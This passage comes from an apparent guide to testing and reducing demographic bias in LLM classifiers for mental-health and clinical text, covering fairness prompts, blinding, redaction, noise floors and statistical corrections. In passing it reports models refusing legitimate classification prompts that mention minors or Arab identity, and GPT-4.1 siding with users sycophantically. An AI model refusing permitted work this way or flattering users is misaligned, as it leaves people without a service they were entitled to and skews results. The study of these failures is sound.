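An instruction can also tell the model to take identity into account. Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Relate*, tested this on written replies to people asking for help, not on classification. They compared an "unaware" prompt, which told the model not to use race, gender or age, with an "aware" prompt, which told it to use them. Trained classifiers then rated the empathy of each reply.

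Under most prompts, GPT-4's replies showed less empathy to people who seemed to be Black than to people whose race was unclear. The gap remained with the unaware prompt, but with the aware prompt the researchers found no statistically significant difference between racial groups. GPT-3.5, however, showed significant differences with both prompts. For Mental-LLaMA, a model trained on mental-health data, the unaware prompt removed the differences in overall empathy.

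A nonsignificant result is weak evidence here because some groups were small. GPT-4 had inferred race from the posts, placing 253 in the Black group, 58 in the Asian group and 47 in the white group. The posts also differed in content, so some of the gap may reflect what people wrote about. When Gabriel and colleagues changed only the writer's apparent race and gender in 11 neutral posts, GPT-4's average empathy score stayed between 0.47 and 0.55.

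An aware prompt is also riskier for classification than for supportive replies. A supportive reply can reasonably refer to someone's background, but a classifier that uses race to decide whether a person is depressed may apply a stereotype. The study provides no evidence that awareness would make TPR or FPR more equal.

### Step-by-step reasoning without a fairness instruction

Some researchers have tried to reduce bias without mentioning it. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published diagnostic cases. They wrote eight versions of each case, covering four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and ran each version three times with every prompt. The models received either written imaging findings or the images themselves.

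The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis. A second prompt asked the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a third asked it to think step by step. With the basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, compared with four with repetition and none with step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy was about the same with all three prompts.

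Chance could explain much of this. Horiuchi and colleagues made 288 comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 14 would be significant even if no real differences existed, and they found 14. Chance alone would produce about five significant results among each prompt's 96 comparisons. Ten and zero both differ noticeably from five, but the comparisons overlap, so significant results tend to occur together. They also did not test whether the gaps themselves changed between prompts.

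The study is still useful because its models are much newer than GPT-4 or Claude 2. Differences between groups were small with every prompt, and GPT-5 showed no significant differences when it worked from written findings. If a model has little bias of this kind, no instruction can reduce it by much. But reasoning does not reliably help elsewhere, as the emergency triage results for Gemini-3-Flash showed.

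Another option is to add better examples, which requires labeled cases. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) reports that including representative past cases in the prompt improved accuracy and fairness in predicting deaths in intensive care.

### Choosing a wording

The table gives the most favorable result for each wording, with the models and the kind of identity cue behind it.

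| Wording | Most favorable result | Models | Identity cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and revise | Disparity down 5.4 points on average | Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 | Label added to a post |
| Role-play | Down 2.6 points | Same three | Label added to a post |
| Imagined identity | Down 2.1 points | Same three | Label added to a post |
| Order to ignore identity | Down 2.0 points | Same three | Label added to a post |
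| Legal warning | Discrimination score of about 0.15 | Claude 2.0 | Details in a short profile |
| Principle, with a cue list | TPR gap between women and men down 0.02 to 0.04 | GPT-4o-mini | Speech in an interview |
| Use identity | No significant empathy gap by race | GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5 | Race inferred from a post |

Check and revise has the best support on mental-health text, but only for stated identity labels and older models. Role-play has weaker support than its place in the table suggests, because *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that giving a model a persona redistributed bias between groups instead of reducing it. For identity that shows only in speech, the only evidence is the small and uncertain change in the depression interviews.

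Tests outside mental health also give mixed results. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, found that a fairness instruction usually reduced demographic differences but increased them for some models. The instruction changed the answers of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 only modestly because these models had relatively little bias to begin with. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026), prompt instructions reduced the effect of identity by 73% on one general benchmark but by only 11% and 10% on two others. A developer can't assume that a wording will work as well on a new task as it did in a published test.

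If a prompt has to state the person's identity, check and revise is a reasonable wording to try first. Using two messages ensures that there is a first answer to check. After the model has given its label and quoted its evidence, the second message might read:

"Look again at the evidence you quoted. Did your label depend on the person's race, gender, age or religion, and not only on the symptoms they described? If so, correct it. Give the final label and say whether it changed."

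Recording both labels lets the developer count how many revisions corrected an error and how many introduced one, separately for each group.

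## Telling the model to ignore identity or removing it

When a text states someone's race or gender, a developer can tell the model to ignore it or remove it from the text beforehand (blinding). Instructions to ignore identity had some success in earlier tests, but those tests compared groups with each other. In January 2026, Christian and Mazor applied a stricter standard in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when race and gender were absent, and found that such instructions moved the answers further from this blind baseline.

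### Distance from the blind answer

Christian and Mazor adapted 65 of the yes-or-no questions that Tamkin and colleagues had used, such as whether to award someone a scholarship. They turned each question into a template whose versions differed only in the identity words and the grammar that goes with them. Filling the templates with each combination of two genders and four races produced 520 versions. Another 65 versions left out race and gender and used "they."

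They tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from OpenAI. Instead of recording only the answer, they measured the log-odds of "yes," the quantity behind Tamkin and colleagues' discrimination score, and called it the response. The unit is the logit. At 0, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and at 3.85 the chance of "yes" is 98%. The distance from the blind answer is then

Distance = |response with race and gender − response without them|

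The table gives the average distance under each instruction.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate based on race or gender" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore all gender and race information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Give the decision you would have made if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions increased the distance for both models, and the last one more than doubled it.

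A large distance can leave the decision unchanged. Adding 3.85 logits raises an even chance of "yes" to about 98%, but it raises a 98% chance only to 99.96%, so the answer would hardly ever change. Christian and Mazor do not report how many answers switched between "yes" and "no," so it is unclear how many people would have been better or worse off. The blind baseline appears to use the plain question, so some of the extra distance could come from the odd wording of "if you didn't know" rather than from a failure to ignore identity.

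### How group bias can fall while the distance grows

The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people under all three. The distances can still be larger because errors in opposite directions cancel in a group average but all add to the distance. In the invented example below, the blind response is 0 for both questions.

| | Loan: woman / man | Scholarship: woman / man | Average gender gap | Average distance |
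|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 3 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 0 | 2 |

The instruction removes the average gap, but the model now favors the woman for the loan and the man for the scholarship, both by more than it favored anyone before. It also leans toward "yes" for everyone.

Both problems appeared in the real data. When the text stated race and gender, Qwen leaned further toward "yes" than when the text omitted them, and the instructions increased this shift. On the scholarship question, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 logits without an instruction and women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's identity. Qwen went from favoring women by 0.22 to favoring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate. The researchers picked out this question as a striking case, so most questions probably changed less.

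GPT-4.1 also overcorrected in a second experiment, which involved disputes such as a quarrel between roommates. It sided with the user too often by default. When told not to favor the user, it became biased against them.

In a depression classifier, a shift toward "yes" in every group would mean more people flagged, which the gap between groups would not reveal.

### Asking a copy that never saw the identity

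Christian and Mazor next tried redaction within a conversation. After giving the model the full question, they added a version without race or gender and told it to consider only that version. Group differences were no longer statistically significant, but the average distance was 3.81 logits for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, still well above the distances with no instruction. A developer who wants a blind answer therefore has to start a new conversation that contains only the redacted text.

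The researchers' remedy automates the removal of race and gender. The model gets a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which can't see the conversation. Ideally, the model sends the copy the question without race and gender, reads its answer and then gives its own. When the researchers supplied a correctly redacted question and the copy's answer, both models mostly accepted that answer. The distance was then smaller than with no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

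The models were less reliable when they had to remove identity themselves. When told to ignore identity, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%, but with "Do not discriminate," they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its messages to the copy, but when told to ignore identity, it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them, compared with 78% for Qwen. Some messages also left out the question. The method also takes more time and computation, and the first model can overrule the copy. In the disputes, both models accepted the copy's answer more readily when it favored the user.

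A developer who knows in advance what to remove can avoid most of these problems by redacting the text with separate software, rather than having a model decide what to remove, and sending the classifier only the redacted version. If a clinic also wants a classification based on the full text, it can run the classifier on both versions and have a clinician review the cases where the results differ.

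### Instructions and blinding in emergency triage

Young and Matthews compared a fairness instruction with blinding in their May 2026 audit of emergency triage. They took 9,368 cases from a Boston hospital's records and wrote a short summary of each, giving an invented first name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications. All but 22 cases had a second version with the other gender and a matching name. Five models rated the urgency of all 18,714 summaries under four prompts, which produced 374,275 usable ratings.

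The plain prompt asked for an urgency level and a brief justification, and another prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The fairness prompt, which the paper calls "debiased," described the model as a nurse "committed to equitable care" and told it to consider only clinical severity. It ended with the instruction "Treat identical clinical presentations identically regardless of who the patient is." The blind condition used the plain prompt, but the researchers deleted the name, age and gender from the summary and changed the pronouns to "they."

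Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the direction ratio in brackets. A ratio of 2 means the female version received the less urgent rating twice as often as the male version.

| Model | Plain | Fairness instruction | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (1.34) | 11.7% (1.10) | 0.5% (1.22) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (2.15) | 11.3% (2.12) | 11.9% (1.00) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (1.11) | 38.1% (0.80) | 4.8% (0.99) |
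| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (0.92) | 34.3% (1.05) | 13.5% (0.93) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (0.92) | 48.9% (0.96) | 63.5% (0.99) |

The fairness instruction clearly helped only Gemini. Its flips became more balanced between women and men, and its agreement with human triage did not fall. The instruction had almost no effect on DeepSeek, which had the strongest bias against women.

GPT-4.1-Nano's flips did not clearly disadvantage either gender with the plain prompt, but they disadvantaged men with the instruction (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio was 0.75 to 0.85). Mistral's flip rate nearly tripled, but its ratio stayed close to 1, so the instruction may have made its ratings more erratic without biasing them against either gender.

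Blinding makes the two versions of a pair identical, so nearly all the flips that remain must be random. Gemini's 0.5% is close to its noise floor of 0.4% (2 changed ratings in 499 reruns). DeepSeek's flip rate of 12.0% with the plain prompt may also have been mostly noise, since its rate on identical text was 11.9%. Its bias showed in the direction of the flips, and blinding removed that pattern.

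Model instability explains the higher flip rates for Mistral and Nemotron better than a failure of blinding, which is how Young and Matthews interpret them. Nemotron gave different ratings to the same text more than half the time, and no fairness prompt can make such an unstable model suitable for triage.

They also conclude that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's gender bias, but this doesn't follow from the direction ratio of 1.25 they found when they removed name and gender but kept age. Both versions of a pair have the same age, so age can't favor one of them once the name and gender are gone. The 1.25 comes from comparing the blinded ratings with the original ones, which still included a name and gender, so it probably reflects the effect of those details.

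### The cost in accuracy

The next table shows agreement with the human triage ratings, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Model | Plain | Fairness instruction | Blind | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
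| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.02 |

Blinding lowered every model's agreement with the nurses, though only slightly for Gemini. The audit can't show how much of this drop comes from removing gender, because the researchers also removed age, which matters for urgency. If the nurses underrated women's symptoms, a fairer model would disagree with them more, so lower agreement isn't always worse.

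Step-by-step prompting lowered agreement for all five models, by 0.13 to 0.59. Young and Matthews suggest that the models listed each possible risk and treated it as a reason for more urgency. By contrast, *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), another study of emergency triage, found much less bias with step-by-step prompting and with reasoning models. The effect may depend on the model and on how the prompt asks for reasoning. A depression prompt that asks for a list of warning signs might lead models to over-flag in the same way, so its false positive rate deserves particular attention.

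### What carries over to mental-health text

Neither study tested psychiatric classification. Christian and Mazor dropped a scenario about a counselor and a patient because the original text specified the counselor's gender and the patient's race. Young and Matthews included psychiatric complaints, but the models rated how urgently patients needed care rather than diagnosing them. The direction ratio for these complaints was 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini, compared with 9.10 and 4.83 for chest pain. The effect sizes in these studies are therefore weak evidence about depression labels.

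The logic of blinding also applies to classifying mental-health conditions, because a word left out of the prompt can't affect the model's output. Models probably differ on this task too, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

Blinding an interview is much harder because the clues to identity are spread through what the person says and how they say it, so there is no identity line to delete. Even perfect blinding would not remove the unequal errors that a cue list can cause.

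### Clues that survive redaction

Real therapy sessions contain many clues to identity. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 to infer personal details from unredacted counseling transcripts. The model found evidence of the client's sex in 86% of them and age in 88%. The researchers note that people often reveal such details through pronouns, family roles and remarks about work. The true answers were unknown, so the figures measure how often the model made a guess, not how often it was right.

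*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compared a model's inferences about users with the true answers. The study used the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which users stated their own demographics. Llama 3.3 70B inferred gender with an F1 score of 0.76, mostly from the first 5% of each history. But it misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men. A classifier given text with identity removed could also infer the wrong identity and let that affect its classification. These histories were much longer than an interview and covered different subjects, so gender may be harder or easier to infer from a clinical conversation.

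Clinicians' notes can also reveal a patient's race after explicit mentions of it are removed. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted words for race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. Given one patient of each race, the best model ranked them correctly 83% of the time at one hospital and 78% at the other. Forty-two physicians could not accurately identify race from the same notes.

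Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anemia. Others came from how nurses wrote about patients. Nurses more often described Black patients as "very difficult" or "very demanding". Notes on white patients discussed anxiety more often, which matters for a psychiatric classifier. Models that Adam and colleagues trained on the redacted notes still reproduced biased treatment decisions in a simulation. These were older, specially trained models, and a prompted model might not use the same clues.

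*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found that race could still be inferred from clinical summaries that rarely mentioned it, probably through other illnesses, medications and social history. The wording of a note can also cause harm even when it doesn't reveal the patient's identity. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), stigmatizing language in notes led nine leading models to recommend less thorough care. If clinicians use such language more often about one group, deleting names and pronouns will not protect that group.

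The closest evidence on depression comes from *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). The researchers assigned a race to patients in hospital notes by changing the internal activations of the model OLMo, without adding race to the text. The model then rated Black patients at higher risk of depression than white patients. If a model infers race from indirect clues, its depression ratings might change in the same way.

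### Redacting a short passage

Suppose a participant says:

"I'm Denise, and I'm 52. Since my husband passed in March, I be up till three. The mothers at my church tell me to be strong, like everybody expects of a Black woman. I don't go on Sundays anymore."

| Original words | Replacement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Denise" | "[name]" | The name no longer suggests a gender. Nothing clinical is lost. |
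| "my husband" | "my spouse" | The speaker's likely gender is less obvious, and the bereavement remains. |
| "I be up till three" | "I'm usually up until three" | The dialect is gone, and the sleep problem still sounds regular. |
| "The mothers at my church" | "People in my community" | Gender and religion are less obvious, but so is the kind of support she has. |
| "a Black woman" | "someone like me" | Race and gender are gone, along with the expectation she is describing. |
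| "52" | No change | Age stays because it may be clinically relevant. |

The result is:

"I'm [name], and I'm 52. Since my spouse passed in March, I'm usually up until three. People in my community tell me to be strong, like everybody expects of someone like me. I don't go on Sundays anymore."

Some clues remain. Someone widowed at 52 is more likely to be a woman, and "Sundays" still suggests church. The redaction has also made the last sentence unclear. The speaker has stopped going to church, which could be a sign of lost interest or withdrawal, but a model reading the redacted version can't tell what she has stopped doing. If people expect her to be strong because she is a Black woman, she may also be playing down her symptoms, which a clinician would want to know.

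Dialect needs the most care when removing signs of identity. In African American English, "I be up till three" means that the speaker is regularly up until three. Changing it to "I'm up until three" would lose that meaning, which matters because PHQ-8 scores depend on how often a problem occurs. A model used for redaction might make this change unprompted. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models were more likely to continue African American English text in Standard American English, and syntactic features triggered this most strongly. Replacing specific words is safer than having a model rewrite the passage, which could also change how often the speaker says "I" or uses a negative word.

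Other languages need different replacements. In French, a tired woman writes "fatiguée" and a tired man writes "fatigué," so removing names and pronouns is not enough. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that models guessed gender in French patient text mainly from such grammatical markers.

A developer can estimate how many identity clues remain in redacted text by asking a separate model to guess each speaker's identity and checking the guesses. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) uses language models this way to check police reports redacted for race before prosecutors decide on charges. Most of the models the researchers tried tended to avoid naming a race, so a refusal to guess doesn't prove that the clues are gone.

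### Which identity facts to keep

*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how sexual orientation and religion affect medical answers, gives three reasons not to rely on removing identity information: some identity facts belong in a clinical assessment, models can infer identity from indirect signals, and a safe model should give stable answers when harmless details change.

Which details the developer should keep depends on what the label means. If a classifier predicts a PHQ-8 score, removing the speaker's race and gender leaves out no symptoms, because neither is part of the score. The developer should still keep every statement about sleep, appetite, mood and how often problems occur.

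A diagnosis requires context beyond the symptoms. Recent childbirth, a bereavement or harassment at work can affect how a clinician interprets the same symptoms, but mentioning childbirth reveals the speaker's sex, and describing harassment may reveal race or religion. A clinic could have the model look for symptoms in the redacted text and leave the diagnosis to a clinician who has the full transcript. The clinician may also be biased, but can ask the patient what an ambiguous remark meant.

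## Testing a prompt before relying on it

The same fairness instruction made one triage model more even-handed and two others less consistent. Developers therefore can't use published results to predict how an instruction will work with another model or kind of text. The only way to find out is to test it with the model, settings and text that the finished classifier will use.

### Include ambiguous cases

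A test of only clear cases can miss bias entirely. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten model configurations to diagnose 1,152 invented patients. They combined 192 descriptions of identity (gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and urban or non-urban home) with three writing styles and two levels of clarity.

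The clear vignettes described anorexia, as in one where the patient counts every calorie and fears gaining weight despite medical warnings. The models answered "anorexia" almost 100% of the time, whatever the patient's identity. For the ambiguous vignettes, they answered "anorexia" 23.6% of the time, and identity had a large effect. They answered major depression for 62% of Black patients, 71% of Latine patients and 24.8% of white patients.

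In the raw percentages, Black patients got a depression label 2.5 times as often as white patients. After adjustment for the other characteristics, their odds of getting the label were 6.09 times as high. Odds are the chance of getting the label divided by the chance of not getting it, so this does not mean they got it six times as often. The odds were higher for Black patients in all ten configurations, from 2.69 times as high for Llama 3.1 8B to 11.72 times for Mistral Large.

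The prompt contained the vignette and a request for only the most likely diagnosis, with major depression, anorexia and generalized anxiety disorder as example answers. It had no fairness instruction, so the study doesn't show whether one would help. Naming depression and anorexia may have made those answers more likely in uncertain cases. The wording was the same for every patient, so it can't explain the racial difference by itself, but it could have made the difference larger.

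The overall difference also reverses among men, where Black patients had 0.48 times the odds of a depression label that white patients had. The overall excess for Black patients came entirely from women. Depression made up more than 70% of the answers for Black women but none of the 720 answers for white women, so about half of the answers for white men must have been depression.

A count of zero across ten models is surprising, since Llama 3.1 8B labeled 62% of all the ambiguous vignettes as depression. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but an accidental difference could produce this pattern. It would be worth checking the published vignettes before relying on the size of the effect.

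It is also unclear which patients were misdiagnosed. In the ambiguous vignette printed in the paper, a patient loses appetite after a stressful event, withdraws from other people, shows little emotion and denies preoccupation with food or weight. Depression fits this description at least as well as anorexia. If depression is the better answer, the models misdiagnosed the white women rather than the Black women. Ambiguous cases can show that identity affects the label, but a developer needs a reference standard to tell which group is worse off.

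A developer testing a depression classifier can take ambiguous cases from interviews with people who scored just above or below the PHQ-8 cutoff of 10. The developer can also make a clear case ambiguous, as McCalla and colleagues did, by weakening a symptom, adding signs of another condition, altering the timeline, softening the severity or leaving out information. Clear cases still belong in the test, because a new instruction should not change their labels.

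### Vary how the text conveys identity

Most tests convey identity in one way, usually with a stated label or a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of conveying it in 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

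| Identity cue | Example from the study | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "User is a Black male" | It may trigger caution that the model learned in training |
| First name | "Tyrone" | A name also suggests age, class and region |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | The wording of the case itself changes |
| Earlier conversation | A question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | It introduces an unrelated topic |

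For each cue, the researchers measured how much the answers changed from those to the same prompts without a cue. If the cues were interchangeable, two cues for the same race would change the answers in similar ways. Names and stated labels mostly did, with an average correlation of 0.84. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at 0.49.

The type of cue used to convey race mattered more than the race conveyed. The same type of cue produced shifts for Black and white users that correlated at 0.98, while different types of cue for the same race produced shifts that correlated at 0.66. Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues led to more favorable answers for Black users and others to less favorable ones.

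In interviews, a speaker's race is more likely to show in dialect than in a stated label. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. A prompt could therefore pass a test that uses stated labels even if the model still classifies speakers of African American English differently.

Dialect is also the hardest cue to test fairly. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate prompts into African American English and had a native speaker review the results. Translating a depression interview could also change how often a symptom seems to occur, so a reviewer should check the symptoms as well as the grammar.

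A test that uses names needs several for each group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used two names per group in part of a November 2026 audit. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men, but almost all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than his on a 10-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than those of the other white man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the audit might have reported a reaction to his name as a bias between groups.

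An effect of the order of the answer options can also be mistaken for an effect of identity. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) asked GPT-4o to match each of a set of sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder to "women," "men" or an unrelated word, "basketball." In a second version, they replaced the gender words with a woman's name and a man's name.

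GPT-4o was asked to assign a gender to symptoms of inattention, not to diagnose anyone. It chose women in 80.4% of its gendered answers when the options were gender words, but in only 38.5% when they were names. The researchers suggest that explicit gender words may activate training against bias, which then overcorrects. The order of the options could be a simpler explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule it out. "Women" always came before "men," while the man's name always came before the woman's, so the model favored the first option in both versions. A developer should randomize the order of the possible labels or keep it the same in every prompt being compared.

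A classifier can have similar accuracy across groups but make different mistakes in each. Pendse and colleagues (2025) changed names, pronouns and descriptions in 97 psychiatric training cases to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate of six models, gave at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, and its accuracy did not differ significantly by race. But it added diagnoses that were not in the reference answer in 70.3% of cases, and it diagnosed cultural bereavement and antisocial behavior only in patients of color. If a classifier can give several labels, the test should also compare its incorrect labels across groups.

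Before adding an identity cue, the developer has to remove any signs of identity already in the text. For *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, a set of tests for mental-health models, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) first removed stated identity and indirect linguistic clues from support conversations. In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) had to delete references to menstruation and some heights before presenting female patients as male. Otherwise, the model would have been responding to an implausible patient as well as to a change of gender.

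### Measure the noise floor

The noise floor depends on how consistently the model labels each case. If it flags a case in a share p of its runs, two independent runs will disagree with probability

Noise floor for one case = 2p(1 − p)

Two runs of the same prompt on the same case will disagree 18% of the time if the model flags that case in 90% of runs, and half the time if it flags it in 50%. Ambiguous cases best reveal bias, but they also tend to be the least stable, so the developer should measure how often repeated runs disagree on those cases rather than on easy ones.

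The floor also depends on the decision, so a floor measured on one task should not be reused for another. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tested one clinical model, pairs of identical runs gave different answers at rates from 2.2% (escalation to intensive care) to 17.9% (caution with controlled drugs).

The direction of the flips helps separate bias from noise. Suppose 120 of 1,000 counterfactual pairs get different labels. Noise alone should produce about 60 flips in each direction. If the model flags only the woman in 75 of those pairs and only the man in 45, an imbalance that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The model can therefore be biased even when its flip rate is close to the noise floor.

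Running each version of the prompt several times and averaging the answers reduces random variation in the results. Every prompt and identity should get the same number of runs. Setting the temperature (which controls how random the output is) to zero also helps, but some commercial services still do not guarantee identical answers. A developer who tests at zero should also test at the temperature the finished classifier will use.

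### Correct for the number of comparisons

Checking four prompts on three racial comparisons and two error rates already requires 24 significance tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 71%.

Two common corrections deal with this problem. The Holm procedure limits the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, accepting results until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the results with the k smallest p-values.

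With p-values of 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.20, only the first result is significant under the Holm procedure, while the first three are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm is the better choice if one false finding could lead a clinic to adopt a bad prompt. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for problems that someone will test again.

A study by Schnepper and colleagues shows why correcting for multiple tests matters. In late 2023, they asked ChatGPT-4 to fill in two questionnaires about 30 published eating-disorder cases. They ran six tests, checking each questionnaire for effects of the patient's gender, sexual orientation and the two combined. Gender affected the mental quality-of-life score (p = 0.04) but not the eating-disorder score (p = 0.88). With six tests, the Holm procedure requires the smallest p-value to be about 0.0083 or lower for any result to be significant at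 the 0.05 level, so the gender effect would not be significant after correction.

### When a careful audit finds no disparity

In the pain audit, Young and Matthews measured noise, corrected for multiple comparisons, and found little evidence of bias. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases written for the study and, for most configurations, 50 that a clinician had written earlier. The models rated each patient's pain and decided whether to offer an opioid. Young and Matthews compared seven combinations of race and sex with white men, using stated labels in some prompts and names in others.

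Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single configuration. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a white man's or gave the Black patient an opioid more often. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer more often than rerunning the same prompt did, but only by a median of half a percentage point.

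These results are good evidence that racial and gender disparities are not universal in current models. They differ from the eating-disorder results, and one likely reason is that the clinician's cases were less ambiguous. In those cases, the medical details explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings, and nine of the 17 configurations offered opioids to at least 95% of white men. Identity could therefore have little effect on the answers, much as in the clear anorexia vignettes. The two studies also used different models and different tasks, with one rating pain and the other choosing a diagnosis.

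The two studies also counted their evidence differently. Young and Matthews treated each medical case as one observation, no matter how many times the models answered it. McCalla and colleagues accounted for differences between models but not for clinical text shared between vignettes, which probably made their confidence intervals too narrow. The effect is too large for this alone to explain it.

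Finding no significant differences does not show that a prompt is fair. To show that a gap is negligible, a developer should first decide how large a gap would matter, then check that the confidence interval lies entirely within that limit. In the audit, every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than one point, but the six cases written for the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points for opioids.

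### Count refusals by group

A model sometimes refuses to classify a text or returns an answer that the software can't read. Leaving these cases out of the calculation can make an unfair classifier look fair. Suppose a classifier handles 100 depressed teenagers and 100 depressed adults as follows:

| | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 20 |
| Refused | 30 | 0 |
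| TPR among answered cases | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of all depressed people flagged | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The usual true positive rate (TPR) shows no gap, although the classifier identifies far fewer of the teenagers. The teenagers may still get help if every refusal goes to a clinician, but they won't if the software treats a refusal as "not depressed."

In *HALF*, two small Llama models did badly when the prompt described the writer as a minor, mainly because they refused to answer. Across all the messages about stress, Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts and Llama 3.1 8B more than 9,900. A test without identity labels would not have revealed the problem, because the 8B model's F1 score on unlabeled prompts was 59.8, not far below the commercial models' 62.7 to 67.3.

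The refusals extended beyond minors. For the 8B model, adding "Arab" lowered F1 by 16.6 points, compared with 11.0 for "Western" and 6.5 for "adult," and *HALF* attributes the drops mainly to refusals. A fairness instruction could itself make refusals more common because it mentions race, disability and other sensitive subjects. The developer should therefore count refusals under every prompt.

Technical failures belong in the same count. In the pain audit, only 70 of 58,080 answers were unusable, but all 70 came from configurations that reasoned before answering. In 46 cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used its whole output allowance on reasoning. Young and Matthews found no sign that these failures depended on the patient's identity, though there were too few failures to detect anything but a large imbalance.

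### Work out the sample size

The number of people with the condition limits what a test can show about TPR. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the 0.05 level, each group needs approximately

n = 7.85 × [TPR₁(1 − TPR₁) + TPR₂(1 − TPR₂)] / (TPR₁ − TPR₂)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the formula gives

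n = 7.85 × (0.1600 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The next table also shows how many people the developer would have to recruit if 25% of them had the condition, or if 8.4% did.

| TPR in the two groups | People with the condition, per group | Recruits per group at 25% | Recruits per group at 8.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 4,360 | 13,000 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 290 | 1,160 | 3,500 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 80 | 320 | 950 |

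Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people. With about 20 depressed women and 20 depressed men, as in DAIC-WOZ, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more.

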